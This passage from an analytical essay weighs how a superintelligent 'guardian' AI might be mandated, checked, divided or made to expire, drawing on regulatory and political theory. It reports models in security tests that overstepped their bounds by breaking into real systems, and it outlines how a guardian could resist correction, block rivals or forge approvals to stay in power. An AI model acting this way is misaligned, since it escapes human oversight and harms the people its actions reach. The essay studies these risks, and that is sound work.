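Most of the legislators' reasons for choosing disclosure wouldn't apply to a guardian, which would have expertise and wouldn't need votes. The evidence dilemma would still apply, but waiting for more evidence is much more dangerous when the threat is a rival superintelligence. The legislators' choice is therefore weak evidence that a guardian should prefer disclosure. Their own preference for it may not last. Spangler reports that New York's governor has already suggested the state could require a "kill switch".

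### Assessors inside the guardian

A guardian could change a great deal between annual audits, so people might want assessors who worked inside it all year. Like auditors in Illinois, they could have access to unredacted documents. Developers there control what is redacted from the report, but the guardian shouldn't have that power. A judge or a panel could make those decisions instead, after seeing the full report. Some redactions would be reasonable, since evidence about how the guardian works could help somebody build a rival. But if they removed the most informative evidence, readers would have the assessors' conclusion without the best grounds for it.

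Assessors would also need a way to act on their findings. In Illinois, an auditor can only report, and only the state's attorney general can sue for a fine.

### A warning to the developer

Under an advisory rule, the guardian would say publicly when it thought a training run was dangerous, but the developer could carry on. The guardian would need only enough information to make a forecast, and might have to rely on what the developer chose to show it. A false alarm could drive away the developer's investors. If the developer ignored a correct warning, everyone would suffer the consequences.

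Outsiders could test part of such a forecast. If the guardian predicted in March that the system would be able to break into a bank's network by June, independent testers could have the system attack a copy of that network in June. They couldn't safely test a prediction that the system would seize power.

A warning might also make the race worse. If the guardian announced that a Canadian company was months from matching it, every other developer would learn that the company's approach worked. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that countries falling behind might take drastic measures, even starting a nuclear war, to stop an enemy from gaining a decisive advantage. The guardian could give its warning privately to avoid this, but then nobody else could check it.

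### Ruling on its own competitors

The guardian decides what happens to systems that could replace it, whichever instrument it uses. Judges normally withdraw from cases they have a stake in. The guardian can't easily do so, because it may be the only system able to assess a superintelligent rival.

Even a guardian without greed or vanity would have a reason to block a rival. Suppose it cares only about preventing catastrophes and believes, correctly, that it is good at this. Any system able to overrule it would then look like a threat to everyone's safety. The guardian would have the same reason if it had come to misunderstand its mandate, because it would still believe it was right.

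The wording of the rule can make this worse. The night-watchman post proposes preventing comparably powerful ASIs "that aren't aligned to it", meaning to the night watchman. If the major powers suspected a flaw in the night watchman and trained a second system to find and expose it, that system might fail this test even if it were loyal to the treaty. A treaty could instead require rivals to be aligned with the treaty itself, but somebody would still have to judge whether they were.

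The post answers the worry about competitors with the night watchman's duty to keep improving itself, which raises the level of AI it can safely allow others to have. Suppose it permits systems up to a tenth as capable as itself, on some agreed scale. As its own score rises from 100 to 1,000, the limit for others rises from 10 to 100, and the Canadian company can have the system it originally wanted.

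This answers the complaint that a guardian would freeze technology, but the conflict of interest remains because the guardian always stays ten times ahead. No independent system ever becomes capable enough to check its work, and if the guardian sells its services to pay for its upgrades, no competitor can offer a better product.

The guardian would also control how fast everyone else's AI could improve, since the post doesn't say how fast the guardian itself must improve. It would hold everyone back if it improved slowly, but rapid improvement would soon make it very different from the system whose training the major powers had verified. Goertzel's nanny avoids drifting this quickly by changing its own intelligence only slowly, but then others would have to wait longer for better AI.

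A higher ceiling isn't necessarily safe for people, either, because a system the guardian could easily defeat might still be far more capable than any human. One reader of the post worried that people could gradually lose power to AI systems without any war or attack, and that a country could use superintelligent propaganda to disrupt another's culture. The guardian might permit such systems because they didn't threaten its own work.

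Outsiders could look for bias by comparing the guardian's decisions. Suppose independent assessors rate 200 proposed systems as equally risky, and half of them would compete with the guardian's own services. If the guardian refuses 60 of the competitors and 10 of the others, it would need to explain the difference. But this method works only for systems that human assessors can rate, and very few developers would ever propose a system that matched the guardian.

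The major powers could also reserve the right to build a second system of equal strength, run by people who don't depend on the guardian. The post's idea of separate American and Chinese night watchmen comes close to this, but it doesn't settle which one prevails when they disagree. A second system could check the guardian's reasoning in a way that people can't, but it would be the kind of system the rule exists to prevent, so the treaty would need to exempt it before the guardian took charge.

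| Instrument | Rule for the developer | What the guardian must observe | Who bears the cost of an error | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may exceed a fixed amount of computation | Chips, electricity and training records; later perhaps research | Developers of harmless large systems; everyone, if a small system is dangerous | Whether a site or run exceeded the cap |
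| Rights protection | Nobody may train a system that seriously endangers others | The system's workings and likely behaviour | The developer, if the guardian acts wrongly; everyone, if it acts too late | Whether the developer got a hearing and compensation, but hardly the prediction |
| Property regime | Nobody may use more computation than their permits allow | Permit holdings, plus everything a cap requires | Newcomers and countries with few permits; everyone, if one buyer collects enough | The register, but not whether the total is right |
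| Licensing | Nobody may train above a threshold without approval | Safety plans, the training run and data-centre customers | Refused applicants and their customers; everyone, after a bad approval | Thresholds and procedure, but seldom the judgement of safety |
| Mandated disclosure | Developers must report risks and incidents but may go ahead | Reports, and enough else to find omissions | The public, if reports are false or nobody acts on them | Published reports and audits, except for redactions |
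| Advisory warning | Developers may ignore the guardian's advice | Enough to forecast the danger | The developer, after a false alarm; everyone, after an ignored warning | Forecasts of testable abilities, but not of catastrophe |

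## Whether the instruments stay separate in one agent's hands

The Canadian company could safely ignore a guardian that could only give warnings. But in most of the proposals the guardian can also disarm an army, and the company's directors would know that. The case for judging each instrument separately assumes that the instruments stay distinct when a superintelligence holds them, and that a mandate can grant some and withhold others. Both assumptions are doubtful if the same agent could use any of the six whenever it chose.

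### Speaking softly

Regulators often combine instruments deliberately. The best-known account of how the pieces fit together is the "enforcement pyramid" of the legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. In an early version, which Braithwaite set out in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, a regulator dealing with a stubborn factory has six steps available:

1. Persuade the managers to obey.
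2. Send a warning letter.
3. Impose a civil fine.
4. Prosecute.
5. Shut the plant or suspend its licence.
6. Revoke the licence.

The regulator moves up a step only when the previous one fails, and forgives a factory that starts to cooperate. Most cases never go beyond the first step.

Braithwaite thinks regulators need the whole pyramid because firms have mixed motives. Most obey most of the time because it is the law, and a regulator who treats them as crooks loses their goodwill. But some obey only when it is profitable, and they exploit a regulator who can only persuade. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, concluded that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the evaders was credible. Persuasion at the bottom of the pyramid therefore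 works partly because of the sanctions at the top.

Braithwaite and his colleagues also sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law. One group, which he calls "Benign Big Guns", had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Broadcasting Tribunal could put a television station off the air, but a lawyer described its usual method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". The researchers couldn't measure whether these agencies got better results than the others. Braithwaite has since narrowed the idea. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites evidence that nonviolent resistance to regimes succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, which counts against the big gun as a general theory of how to change conduct.

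A guardian able to disarm armies would have a very big gun, even if its mandate allowed it only to raise an eyebrow. Suppose it advises a country to close a military laboratory, which would cost $1 billion. The government thinks the advice is mistaken. But it also suspects that the guardian might disarm a country that refused, which it would count as a loss of $500 billion. It will close the laboratory if it puts the chance of this above 1 in 500. In general, a government obeys advice it disagrees with whenever

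*q* > *c* / *D*,

where *q* is the chance of punishment, *c* is the cost of obeying and *D* is the damage the guardian could do. The more powerful the guardian, the less suspicion it takes.

The government still has a legal privilege to keep the laboratory open, but in practice it behaves as if the guardian had banned the laboratory. This is a serious problem for the claim that warnings are the safest instrument, because that claim depends on people being free to ignore them. The guardian may not want this result. It could promise never to punish a refusal, but that would work only if the government believed the promise almost completely.

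One answer is to make sure the guardian can't disarm anybody. The weaker night watchman, which relies on diplomacy, would give warnings much closer to ordinary advice, at least until it acquired weapons by trade or persuaded somebody to hand them over.

Braithwaite's theory also gives designers a reason to add instruments. An agency whose only real sanction is drastic has trouble using it, because nobody will accept closing a television station over a minor offence. A guardian that could only destroy weapons would have the same difficulty with a country that failed to report one vial of a virus. Its designers would be tempted to add fines, inspections and licences so that it could respond in proportion. They would have good evidence for doing so, since Carrigan and Harrington also conclude that regulatory approaches often work better together. But a guardian with every step of the pyramid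 would have nearly all the powers that a cautious mandate was supposed to withhold.

In ordinary government, different people control different steps of enforcement. An inspector can threaten to prosecute, but a court decides whether the factory broke the law, so managers who think the inspector is wrong can refuse to comply and defend themselves in court. A treaty could copy this by letting the guardian warn and investigate while governments voted on each sanction. Voting might be quick enough to deal with an unreported vial, but probably not an invasion.

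### A master who never interferes

Most taxpayers pay without coercion, although they know that the tax office could use it. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, Valerie Braithwaite (2007) expects this when the authority is legitimate and takes the democratic will of the people seriously. A guardian might be polite and accurate and still lack that legitimacy.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives one reason, drawn from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. An agent dominates people if it has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not it ever does. The traditional example is a slave who escapes beatings only because his master is kind.

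On this view, a guardian mandated only to give warnings dominates people as much as one with all six instruments, if both could disarm any country and nobody could stop them. When a human institution dominates people, they can replace its officials, narrow its powers or strengthen its overseers. Rost argues that these remedies don't address domination that comes from the gap in capability itself.

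A defender of the guardian could reply that it differs from the kind master because people chose its character. If the major powers trained it to respect its mandate and can retrain it when they disagree with it, they have real control. This is a reasonable answer for those powers, but a weaker one for a Kenyan farmer whose government had no vote on the training, or for anyone born after retraining had become impossible.

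### Rost's six tests

Non-domination is one of six tests that Rost applies to a superintelligence with limited authority. His imagined case is quite favourable to a guardian. The system has a fixed domain, such as monitoring existential risks, and it at least tries to follow its mandate. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its authority.

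| Test | Question | Human institution for comparison | Rost's verdict on the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | A sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
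| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | EU parliaments' right to object | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Does everything else keep working if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

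A structural failure, in Rost's sense, would affect any system that fits the description, however well built. He traces the two hardest failures to an assumption that political theorists have never had to state, which is that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

Rost also argues that checks which are independent in human government would fail together. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint another. With a superintelligence, all these checks depend on whether overseers can judge its performance.

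Checks on the guardian let through far more abuses when their failures are correlated. If three independent checks each catch 70 per cent of abuses, only 2.7 per cent get past all three. If all three rely on the same committee, which understands 70 per cent of what the guardian does, 30 per cent get past, and the second and third checks add nothing.

Rost's argument is convincing for decisions that rest on a prediction, such as refusing a licence because a virus might escape. It is less convincing for precise rules, because an owner can still use an electricity bill to prove that the guardian closed a data centre too small for the rule to cover. The instruments therefore still differ somewhat in how easily people can detect overreach. To correct it, however, the owner needs somebody who can make the guardian reopen the data centre, and a guardian that can resist correction can do so whichever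 instrument it has misused.

### Three routes to a larger mandate

A mandate that withholds licensing in its first year may not withhold it in its fiftieth. Rost describes three routes by which a superintelligence's authority could grow:

- **Voluntary expansion.** Legislatures see how well the guardian does its first job and give it others. After it stops a plague, they might ask it to license laboratories.
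- **Crisis.** The guardian acts beyond its mandate in an emergency, and governments approve afterwards because it worked. It might close every airport during an outbreak without any authority to do so.
- **Unclear boundaries.** The guardian finds connections between its own subject and others. If droughts cause wars, a guardian responsible for peace could claim a say over dams.

Rost suggests a different remedy for each of the three routes: a constitution that is hard to amend, emergency procedures written in advance, and an independent body to rule on boundaries. A guardian would need all three remedies, because the routes are open at the same time.

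Even a small yearly chance that a mandate will expand adds up over decades. If a mandate withholds five instruments, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of being permanently added to it, the chance that it still withholds all five after 50 years is about 8 per cent.

The European Union has a formal defence against this kind of growth. When enough national parliaments complain that a proposed law would take over something member states could do themselves, the European Commission has to reconsider. The parliaments first reached the threshold in 2012, when 12 of them objected to a proposed regulation on workers' collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because it lacked support among governments. The Commission could legally have carried on, so the parliaments' objection was in effect a warning to a more powerful body, and it may have worked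 only because the proposal was going to fail anyway.

Voluntary expansion, in which people freely vote to give a guardian more work, is the hardest route to object to because calling it overreach seems strange. But later voters may be unable to take the powers back, and the guardian could help to produce the vote if it argues better than any human. A mandate could at least forbid the guardian to comment on its own powers.

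### Whether the test is rigged

Rost takes his tests mostly from democratic and republican theory, which expects people to understand and challenge those who govern them. The guardian unsurprisingly fails these tests, because he has defined it as far more intelligent than any human.

Rost answers this charge of circularity in two ways. First, he points out that the tests give varied results for human institutions, whereas a rigged test would fail them all. Central banks largely pass on accountability, for example, and the sentencing algorithm partly fails on legitimacy. Second, he proposes to state the theory's assumptions openly and ask at each failure whether the fault lies with the superintelligence or with the theory.

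The first answer isn't enough, because tests that sort human institutions sensibly may still be unfair to a superintelligence. An exam written in Latin can separate good Latin students from bad ones and still fail every physicist who never learned the language. The second answer is better, but it makes the verdict depend on the premise that legitimate power requires reasons citizens can follow. People who don't accept that premise will conclude that the theory needs changing.

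The charge applies mainly to legitimacy and non-domination. A single guardian is a single point of failure whatever one thinks of democracy, and its mandate could grow under a dictatorship too. Rost considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of the six tests, but accepts that existing institutions don't fully satisfy all of them. A failure therefore shows that a proposal lacks something, though people tolerate some of the same defects in the institutions they have.

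The legitimacy failure also depends on how hard the guardian's reasoning is to follow. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see the reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not understand. Better tools might fix opacity, but he expects incomprehensibility, because a system restricted to thoughts that humans can follow would lose its advantage. That seems too strong, since some answers are much easier to check than to find. A guardian might find a peace agreement that nobody else could have found but that diplomats could understand once they read it. But its forecast of a war 30 years away might give them nothing similar to check.

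### Deferring to a better judge

The philosopher Joseph Raz's defence of authority doesn't require people to understand the directions they follow. On his "service conception", as Rost presents it, an authority is legitimate when following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do. A captain who wants to avoid rocks has reason to obey a harbour pilot whose instructions make no sense to him, as long as he knows that ships with this pilot rarely sink.

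Governments already have reason to prevent plagues, which could justify obeying a guardian that is better at it. The argument is much weaker for dividing up galaxies, because people disagree partly about what they have reason to do, and no record of past successes could settle that.

Raz limits the argument to cases in which people can judge the authority's performance. Rost sees two obstacles to judging a superintelligence. Its actions may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and it could influence the measurements people use to judge it. Both obstacles are less worrying for frequent, visible hazards such as floods than for a plague that never happened. A guardian could therefore earn this kind of authority over floods but still lack it over the catastrophes it was built to prevent.

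A blunter defence is that institutions are legitimate if they produce good results. Rost calls this the strongest case for AI governance, and it is especially strong for a guardian, because a fair procedure benefits nobody if humanity goes extinct. Nobody has reliable figures for the risks, but suppose the chance of extinction this century is 10 per cent without a guardian, while with one there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. Somebody who considers tyranny no worse than extinction should then prefer the guardian, since the total risk falls from 10 per cent to 6. A follower of Pettit would object that the guardian makes domination certain.

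Rost replies that people still need a way to tell whether the results are good. They would have to choose what to measure, and the superintelligence might be the only one able to tell whether the measurements captured what people cared about. This is a serious problem for an AI that runs an economy, but less so for a guardian, because anyone can see whether a billion people have died. But a century without catastrophe doesn't show that the guardian prevented one, and people might not notice if it had manipulated them.

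The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the view that an adviser's excellent results entitle it to rule. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, but required warnings about its limitations and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence. Rost notes that this division between advising and deciding works because judges can still assess an offender themselves, and doubts whether it would survive a much larger gap in ability.

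### Reckless models in security tests

Formally withholding a power is useful only if the guardian treats the limit as binding. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided some evidence about current AI systems in September 2026, when it assessed four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

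Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish the task. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually carried on when the researchers reran the episode. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they did. Its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. In a simulated version of one such test, the most reckless model took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

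These findings show that an AI system can go beyond its intended bounds without being hostile or wanting power. It may care too much about the job and interpret the facts in whatever way lets it continue. A guardian with the same fault might decide that a military exercise was an invasion because that would let it act.

The incidents don't show that a guardian would behave this way. These models were far less capable than a superintelligence, and the testers had asked them to attack something. The night-watchman proposal also assumes that people have basically solved alignment before they build a guardian. The models didn't disobey a clear mandate either, because their instructions didn't say which systems they could attack. When the researchers gave one of them more clues that it had no authorisation, it went ahead much less often. Explicit limits therefore seem to help, which is mildly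 encouraging for anyone drafting a mandate.

### Dividing the guardian

If people can't rely on one agent to leave some of its powers unused, they could divide the powers among different agents. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests several ways to do this, but none of them divides the powers by instrument.

Dividing the guardian by instrument would fit the six definitions most closely. One system would issue warnings, another would grant licences, and a third would enforce bans. The warning system would have no robots or weapons, so a government that ignored it would have less to fear. But if the enforcement system always acted on those warnings, governments would soon treat the two systems as one. The licensing system would also need an enforcer to stop unlicensed work. The division would therefore help only if the enforcement system sometimes refused to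 act on the other systems' decisions.

If each hazard had its own system, a fault in the one that handles plagues would leave the others working. But the system responsible for AI would have to be able to defeat any dangerous AI, including the other guardians if they went wrong, so it could end up in charge of all of them. The boundaries would also be unclear, since a virus designed by an AI would fall under two systems.

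The post's version of checks and balances divides the work by branch, with separate systems to decide, review and act. One commenter thought something like this would be necessary because even an aligned AI would probably have values beyond its job, so nobody could trust it to be politically neutral. If the deciding system oversteps in one decision in 100, and the reviewer independently misses one overstep in 100, only one decision in 10,000 goes wrong.

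But the reviewer's errors might not be independent of the deciding system's. Anthropic tested whether a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have caught the company's incidents. It would have missed the worst one, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. A guardian's reviewer should therefore examine the facts itself rather than rely on the deciding system's explanation. People could review slow decisions, such as who may settle a planet.

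A division by nation, such as American and Chinese night watchmen that watch each other, at least gives each side a checker as capable as the system it is checking, but nobody would settle their disagreements. A commenter preferred completely separate jurisdictions, with people free to move to whichever watchman suited them. This answers part of Pettit's objection, because people can leave a guardian without having to understand it. But a plague can spread between jurisdictions, so the most lenient watchman could endanger everybody. If each of ten watchmen has a 1 per cent chance a year of letting a plague escape, the world faces a risk of nearly 10 per cent a year.

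Division by branch seems the most useful of these divisions against overreach, because its reviewer's only job is to enforce the mandate. Rost also thinks any workable proposal would probably need several systems that check one another. His framework assumes a single agent, and he accepts that using several agents might change some of its results.

### Expiry dates and amendments

People could also limit how long a guardian keeps its powers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative research note, considers how the first project to build human-level AI might quickly develop superintelligence, disarm every other military power and become a world government in practice. It favours an explicitly temporary arrangement that the members must renegotiate after a set number of years. The precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim agreements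 in 1964. The delay would give people more time to think about the permanent arrangement and let them use advanced AI to help design it.

Intelsat couldn't force its members to renew, but countries that had lost their armies to a guardian, or to whoever controlled it, would negotiate from a much weaker position. Forethought recommends that several democratic governments share control from the beginning, partly so that the others could resist if one became more authoritarian. It also suggests fixed, weighted votes for each country. If votes followed population, a country could seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But fixed votes could become very unfair as real populations changed, which is another reason to renegotiate them.

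The night-watchman post relies instead on amendment by a consensus of the major powers. It suggests that the treaty should not name those powers, in case the United States or China no longer matters much in 100 years. Somebody would then have to decide which countries count as major, and it should not be the night watchman.

The two methods differ mainly in what happens when the powers fail to reach consensus. Suppose five powers must all consent, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. All five consent only about a third of the time. If amending the mandate requires consensus, it stays the same in the other two-thirds of cases, however badly it is working. If renewing the mandate requires consensus, the guardian disappears in those cases, perhaps because one country withheld consent so that it could start a war.

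A treaty could let the instruments expire at different times. The power to allocate space might lapse after ten years unless the members renewed it, while the power to give warnings continued. If the members failed to agree on renewal, the world would still have a guardian, though a weaker one. Expiry dates would also reverse the usual direction of scope drift, since powers would disappear unless people acted to keep them.

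Any expiry date depends on the guardian giving up its powers. A Roman dictator had a limit of six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days. Rost explains that this worked while other Romans could still punish a dictator who refused to go. He adds that emergency powers in modern states have tended to outlast their emergencies. A guardian might accept an expiry date because it was trained to, or because it saw the value of keeping people's trust. But Clark argues that sincere concern for human welfare might not be enough.

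A safer method is to make the guardian's computers stop unless enough governments renew the permits for its chips each year. The same kind of permit could meter other companies' AI training. Without renewal, the guardian would have to act to stay in power, for instance by forging signatures or building its own chips, and people might notice. They would also need to be sure that the world could manage when the chips stopped.

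### Many AIs instead of one

Peterson and colleagues reject the search for a single benevolent guardian in favour of many AI systems, with many different owners and purposes, none of which can dominate the rest. They argue that if people can give one superintelligence the right goals, they should also be able to prevent it from taking over, and should use that ability to spread the technology widely. But these are different problems, because a designer might know how to make one system obey a treaty without knowing whether a thousand systems would avoid conflict with one another.

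Their model is the US Constitution, whose drafters tried to prevent the worst outcomes without designing an ideal government. They set institutions against one another and accepted the resulting delays. Rost's point about comparable minds applies here too, because the people in Congress, the courts and the presidency were about equally intelligent. Many AI systems could check one another in the same way, but that wouldn't necessarily protect people, who would be the weakest party. Peterson and colleagues want people to have property so that they keep some bargaining power after AI makes their skills nearly worthless. They favour a proposal for an "Inheritance Day", when everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources in space, mostly held in trust at first.

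The scheme also depends on very secure computers. Peterson and colleagues point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof of its security and has withstood a deliberate attack by experts. To the extent that such a proof holds, it holds against an attacker of any intelligence, so not every check weakens as AI becomes more capable. But the proof assumes that the hardware is sound, and a manufacturer could hide a trapdoor in a chip. It also would not stop an AI from persuading someone to let it out. Peterson and colleagues doubt that people are so gullible, though the later experiments on persuasion make that doubt harder to share.

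The automatic monitors in their proposed surveillance network would also watch one another. If one malfunctioned, the others would take immediate physical action against it. The network would have what they call "an effective monopoly of force", so it too would be a guardian, though without a single centre. Someone would still have to decide what it could forbid and whether it could license exceptions.

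The transition to this network would be dangerous. Peterson and colleagues want every country to release the network at the same moment, after designing it in the open. But one country might be ready to build it before the others, and could use the same technology to attack first. Even a country that didn't want war might strike because it feared a rival was about to. Peterson and colleagues admit they have no simple answer.
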